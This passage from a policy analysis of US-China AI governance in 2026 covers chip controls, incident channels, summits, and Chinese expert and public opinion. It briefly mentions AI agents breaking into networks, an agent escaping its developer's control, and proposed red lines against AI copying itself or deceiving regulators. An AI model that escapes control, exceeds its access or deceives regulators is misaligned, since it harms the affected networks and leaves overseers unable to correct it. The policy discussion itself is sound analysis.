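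The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it formally cancelled the rule, including its control on model weights. A month earlier, Beijing had proposed its own control on weights, which would probably reach further than the American one because it may cover published weights.

China introduced pre-release testing before the United States did, but there is no sign that the drafters of Trump's voluntary programme had China's system in mind. The two countries test for different things, but a shared procedure can still be useful because American testers have methods for finding some of the dangers that Chinese reviews leave out.

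Advocates of regulation in each country cite the other country's rules. Sheehan cites China's rules to reassure Americans, and the proposal for Chinese frontier safety policies cites California's law to support similar plans in China. Neither example shows that foreign rules have changed an official's mind.

Foreign rules can help an advocate only if the advocate's audience believes the rules are about safety. Chinese AI rules will not reassure an American who regards them as nothing but censorship. A Chinese official who sees chip controls, the accusations about distillation and the campaign against Chinese models as parts of one American policy will probably see American safety rules as part of it too.

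### Safety rules and trade weapons

To judge whether a measure is likely to improve safety, it helps to ask whether the measure depends on what a model can do or on who made or uses the model, and whether it also applies to the country's own companies.

| Measure | What triggers it | Does it bind the country's own companies? | Probable effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Where the buyer or user has its headquarters | They limit sales but not AI development | Useful if the United States spends the extra lead on caution |
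| US order of June 2026 | The user's nationality | Yes, because Anthropic had to cut off everyone | Small, with some stronger safeguards afterwards |
| Chinese instruction against Anthropic | The developer | No | Very small |
| US government bans on Chinese models | The developer's country | No | Protects official data but not the public |
| US action against distillation | Copying by foreign companies | No | Delays the spread of dangerous abilities |
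| China's draft export controls | The model's abilities, size or rank | Yes, but only for exports | Potentially large if they keep dangerous weights closed |

A measure can fail on both counts and still help. Chip controls depend on nationality, but without them the United States would be less able to slow down. They become a problem when a government uses them as a substitute for domestic rules, because restricting a rival's chips while leaving its own developers free makes the race more one-sided without making anyone's AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues' model also suggests that enmity makes developers less careful, and each new restriction probably increases that enmity.

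Beijing also cannot get relief from the chip controls by making Chinese AI safer, because none of the American conditions for selling the best chips concern safety. Offering chips in return for safety rules would give Beijing a reason to adopt them, but Sheehan expects such bargains to produce half-hearted testing. That is less of a risk if individual models gain market access by passing a test, because the company would need to pass for each new model and the testers could check the result themselves.

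### Third countries

A strict rule in the United States or China might drive developers or data centres elsewhere, but American chip controls would still apply to them in many places. After the November rule, sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to about 45 countries, whoever the buyer is. The five most recently added are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Some older rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

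These controls target Chinese users, so they would do much less to stop an American developer from training abroad. Companies headquartered in the United States can ship chips to the five new countries without a licence if they meet reporting requirements. An American company could therefore escape a limit on domestic data centres by training its next model in Malaysia. Washington would at least learn from the monthly reports how many chips had gone there and who had received them. A limit on training would have to apply to American companies wherever they train, or they could avoid it legally.

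A developer that moved its headquarters would lose this exemption and would need a licence in any of the five countries. The United Arab Emirates would be an easier destination, because the Commerce Department presumes it will approve most exports there. Much of the world is outside the list of 45, so a company that moved there and served no large Chinese customers might need no licence. It would still have to obey New York's law to sell its models in New York, but the state could do little to restrain what it built for other markets.

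Chinese companies have less freedom to relocate. The American rules apply based on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so they still cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A company that also moved its parent abroad would have to follow China's export rules, which since October have treated transferring control of listed AI technology to a foreign owner as an export that companies must register.

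Some third countries are writing their own rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such records could help reveal a large training run by a company from any country. Malaysia may have been responding to American pressure, but it did not need a treaty to make the rule.

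The June suspension could push other countries away from American models. Foreign customers who had done nothing wrong lost their best model in an evening, and MacCarthy doubts that Washington can now persuade other countries to give up Chinese models. A hospital or bank abroad could protect itself by running an open-weight Chinese model, which no government can switch off. A rich country might build its own frontier model. Either choice would weaken the two-country approach, which depends on Washington and Beijing having authority over nearly all frontier developers.

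The November rule could give Washington some influence over safety abroad. The Commerce Department will judge data-centre licences case by case, but it has not said what factors it will consider and is taking comments on the rule until January 2027. It could require the data centres to report very large training runs, as Belfield proposed for domestic ones. This requirement would work only while other countries need chips that the United States controls, and Beijing is already trying to end its dependence on them.

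## What the two governments, their experts and their publics say

Parallel regulation is attractive partly because a global treaty looks out of reach, but it will work only if each government has its own reasons to regulate. In 2026, American officials rejected global rules for AI outright, while Chinese officials called for rules led by the United Nations but dismissed calls to slow down. The two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but by early December they had announced neither a definition of an incident nor the follow-up talks they had promised by November.

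### What multilateral efforts have produced

No international agreement on AI binds both the United States and China.

| Agreement | United States | China | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Led it | Co-sponsored it | No |
| Seoul summit statement, May 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Only on states that ratify it |
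| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed | No |

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note that China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) joined the safety pledges companies made there. At Paris the following year, China joined the governments' statement and the United States, which had joined the one at Seoul, did not.

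The only binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights among its 46 member states. It requires countries to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it exempts national security and doesn't limit how capable a model may be, so it would do little about the dangers of frontier AI even if every country ratified it.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can make rules.

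Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that three years is a short time, since thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Scientists have also found some common ground that treaty negotiators could use. At a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers in the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators.

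The direction of American policy is a bigger obstacle than the slow start. Washington led the UN resolution in 2024. By September 2026, it was asking the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

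On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed to hold formal talks on AI and set up an emergency line for AI incidents, the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance reported. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the title does not imply any agreement about machines far more capable than humans.

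The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The two governments disagree about whether their AI dialogue should lead to global governance. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

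Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles the technical exchange that Sheehan recommends. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

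Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how far the agreement goes, because Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version might still allow a drone to choose and attack a single target. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)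 quotes both accounts. Xi's general appeal is compatible with Bessent's statements but does not confirm a specific military commitment.

The promised exchange may not have happened. A South China Morning Post report, summarised in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, said that the dialogue's status was unclear in early December and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting about it in Shenzhen. Officials may have talked privately, but neither government has published a result. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

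Some observers think Beijing benefits from talks that lead nowhere. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, as saying China's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking about the summits in general, where trade and Taiwan mattered more than AI. The United States also contributed to the poor result by tightening its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

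Even so, a treaty with inspections looks distant. The two governments needed only to define an incident and name someone to call, and after ten weeks they had not publicly done either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

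### Why an incident channel needs national rules

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told the American government broadcaster VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other about AI accidents, each would need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would also probably need technical staff to run the communication channel.

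The United States does not yet have such a system. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, California's SB 53 might not require the company to report it if nobody was hurt. Any report would go to a state emergency office that has no role in foreign policy. The federal government could hear about the attack from the hospital before it heard from the company.

The FRONTIER Act would widen the duty to report, but Congress has not passed it. Gong Ke, who heads a government-backed institute on AI strategy in China, also wants mandatory incident reporting. He suggests that the two countries make the channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents companies must report.

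The threshold for notification is hard to set. Triolo thinks an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but could produce a lot of notifications. Chan's would be easier to manage, but one government might never tell the other about a near miss that revealed a new danger.

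Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Governments have good reason to report accidents, because a warning can keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. They have no such reason to report an attack they ordered, so the channel would offer little protection against deliberate attacks. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. A detailed account of how an agent escaped would also reveal what the model can do and where its developer's security is weak.

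Triolo's argument implies that national rules on incident reporting should come first, because an agreement between the two countries would be empty without them. Opponents of national rules often say the reverse, that the United States should not act until China agrees to do the same. A reporting law is worth having even if the agreement fails, because the country's own officials would learn about accidents sooner. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise thinks the most realistic aim for the talks is a conversation about risks and what each country can do within its own system.

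### The American position

Trump opposes international limits on AI and is suspicious of domestic ones. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition. He had also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China. SCSP notes that neither country agreed at the summit to slow anything down.

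Trump was slightly more cautious in Shenzhen, where he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

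These statements seem to rule out a treaty while Trump is president. They are a less reliable guide to domestic policy, because he also signed the June order on testing and the White House accord. Both are voluntary, so his record suggests he will accept some oversight if companies agree to it. A catastrophe or a change in public opinion could persuade him to go further.

Bessent puts more of the responsibility on companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's management rather than its agents. He also said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which overlooks the competition between them.

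House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its advantage over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI, and that companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports his remarks, citing Reuters. Johnson's view matters less after the midterm elections because Democrats take control of the House in January. Few lawmakers have proposed a moratorium, and his argument does not apply to a law that only requires audits or incident reports.

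If Qian is right that the fear of losing to China is mainly psychological, it will probably outlast Johnson's majority, whatever happens to the American lead.

### The Chinese position

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Guo said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global governance. He wanted all countries to promote open and inclusive AI together. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because Beijing regards AI as essential to its sovereignty (The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)).

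China refuses to slow AI development but is still willing to regulate it. That same weekend, the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political system, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Beijing also published an updated AI risk framework that month. The government had confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law.

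China's support for UN leadership on AI does not mean it supports the treaty that safety advocates want, which would limit how capable AI becomes. In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and he offered to help developing countries build their own AI. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. These plans would spread advanced AI more widely, and a UN system devoted mainly to access could even make dangerous models harder to control.

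Beijing also risks little by calling for UN rules while Washington refuses to consider them. Nobody will find out whether China would accept inspectors in its laboratories unless the United States offers to accept them too. The Shenzhen summit did not test this. Singh (2026) argues in *Shenzhen APEC* that the leaders' agreed wording concealed their disagreement over AI governance, and all the summit's commitments were voluntary.

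### What Chinese experts say about slowing down

To find out what Chinese people who work on AI think of pacing, Sheehan and Zhuang examined government and state media reactions to Amodei's essay and coverage in China's technology and business press, and drew on conversations with members of the country's AI policy community. They found scepticism rather than outright rejection, much as in the United States. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, while others thought a slowdown would not work. A few influential people were interested in pacing as a response to frontier risks, but the community as a whole was "in no way embracing" it.

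The timing of Beijing's reaction supports the view that it objected mainly to what Amodei wrote about China. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of AI companies had already said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but officials did not respond. In September, officials reacted within days when Amodei combined the same idea with a call for tighter chip controls and an attack on the Chinese Communist Party.

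The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei's plan was more detailed and came shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. But it suggests that an American proposal without the chip controls would be better received. This is a problem for Amodei, whose plan depends on those controls to preserve the lead.

The study does not measure how common these opinions are. Sheehan and Zhuang do not report how many people they spoke to or how they chose them, and officials willing to discuss pacing with Americans may be unusually open to it. The conversations show that some influential people in China take the idea seriously, which official statements had given little reason to expect.

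Other Chinese experts are openly hostile. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Many Americans say the same about China. People who think like Ma would have far less than the two-thirds confidence needed in the second payoff table.

At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. But he also pointed to aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

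Gao and Amodei disagree about a general slowdown, but Gao's exception means they might support some of the same rules. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. A system that can rewrite its own goals is a related danger. Limits on either would be hard to enforce. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that a company may not know in advance when its model will exceed the limits set for it.

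Chinese analysts also worry about American regulation. They expect that if Congress slows American developers, it will take matching steps against Chinese ones so that nobody can accuse it of handing victory to Beijing. Many suspect that the two countries distrust each other too much to agree on new principles, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Some admit in private that Chinese companies would suffer badly without American chips, although officials insist in public that China does not want the chips.

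China will have less reason to copy American limits on AI if they come with new chip controls, which complicates the case for parallel regulation. Congress could make a safety law look less hostile by keeping it separate from the controls, but the law might then be harder to pass.

### The dangers each country fears

Chan explains why Chinese policymakers worry less than Americans about AI escaping human control. The leading American companies are trying hard to make AI improve itself and believe they may soon succeed. Chinese companies are attempting this too, but they have less compute and expect it to take much longer. A government that thinks the danger is far away has little reason to accept a slowdown now, especially while its companies are trying to catch up.

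Opinion inside Chinese companies may be changing faster than official policy. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressed a commitment to building artificial general intelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take both this goal and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He added that the companies expect to build on American work on safety and security. If so, American safety research is a public good that China can use for free, and it could make Chinese models safer, but only if the companies apply it.

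Chan sees cyberattacks as one of two frontier risks that have already caught Beijing's attention. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a senior Chinese security official warned that critical infrastructure was now vulnerable to attacks by AI. An American security company used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users.

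The other is AI that acts outside human control. Chinese state media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely. But the agents belonged to an American company, so Beijing might see runaway AI as a foreign threat rather than a danger from its own laboratories. It could then strengthen its network defences without restricting what Chinese companies train.

Both governments have an interest in preventing terrorists from making viruses with AI and in keeping autonomous systems out of their networks. But each fears that the other will use AI to attack it, so their interests overlap less on cyber weapons than on terrorism or accidents. Chan suggests that each country begin by acknowledging how the other sees the risks, before they debate a slowdown or an arms control treaty.

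Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in April 2024 and coded them line by line in the original languages to find shared concerns. The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. They overlapped strongly, for example, on the need for AI systems to be transparent to users.

Agreement on paper may mean little in practice, because governments can use the same word for different aims. A Chinese rule on transparency, for example, may also serve censorship. The researchers settled differences in coding through discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. They also gave considerable weight to Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. The study is better evidence of topics the two sides could discuss than of rules they would both adopt.

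China also has domestic reasons to regulate AI that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fears of AI taking people's jobs have risen sharply over the past two years among the public, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party also worries about the public's fears because unemployment can cause unrest. This could lead to rules on when companies may replace workers with AI, which might slow AI's spread through the economy without making frontier models safer.

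An opinion article in the New York Times in November predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed this as fiction and claimed that China was already combining rapid development with safety measures. A state newspaper would probably deny such a prediction whether or not it was true. The stronger evidence against the prediction is that Beijing has eased pressure on its technology companies when it believed China was behind, and China still trails the United States.

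### What surveys can and cannot establish

Surveys find that the Chinese public is much more positive about AI than the American public. In *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*, a poll of people in 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) also describes high optimism among China's public and policymakers in March 2026.

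Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. More importantly, answers to a question about AI products and services are weak evidence of support for safety rules. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still want the government to test whether the chatbot can help people make a pathogen.

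In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% of 5,410 American adults said they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. So did 56% of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. This suggests that public opinion is not the main obstacle to regulating AI in the United States. But the question did not mention China, and support might fall if people were told that a rule would reduce the American lead over China.

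AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About as many wanted faster progress over the next five years as wanted slower progress, even though the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only about 15% of those contacted took part, so the results may not represent the field.

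The Ipsos, Pew and Grace surveys all came before the accidents of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds. None of them measured whether people in both countries would accept slower AI development at home if the other country kept going, though that evidence would be the most useful.
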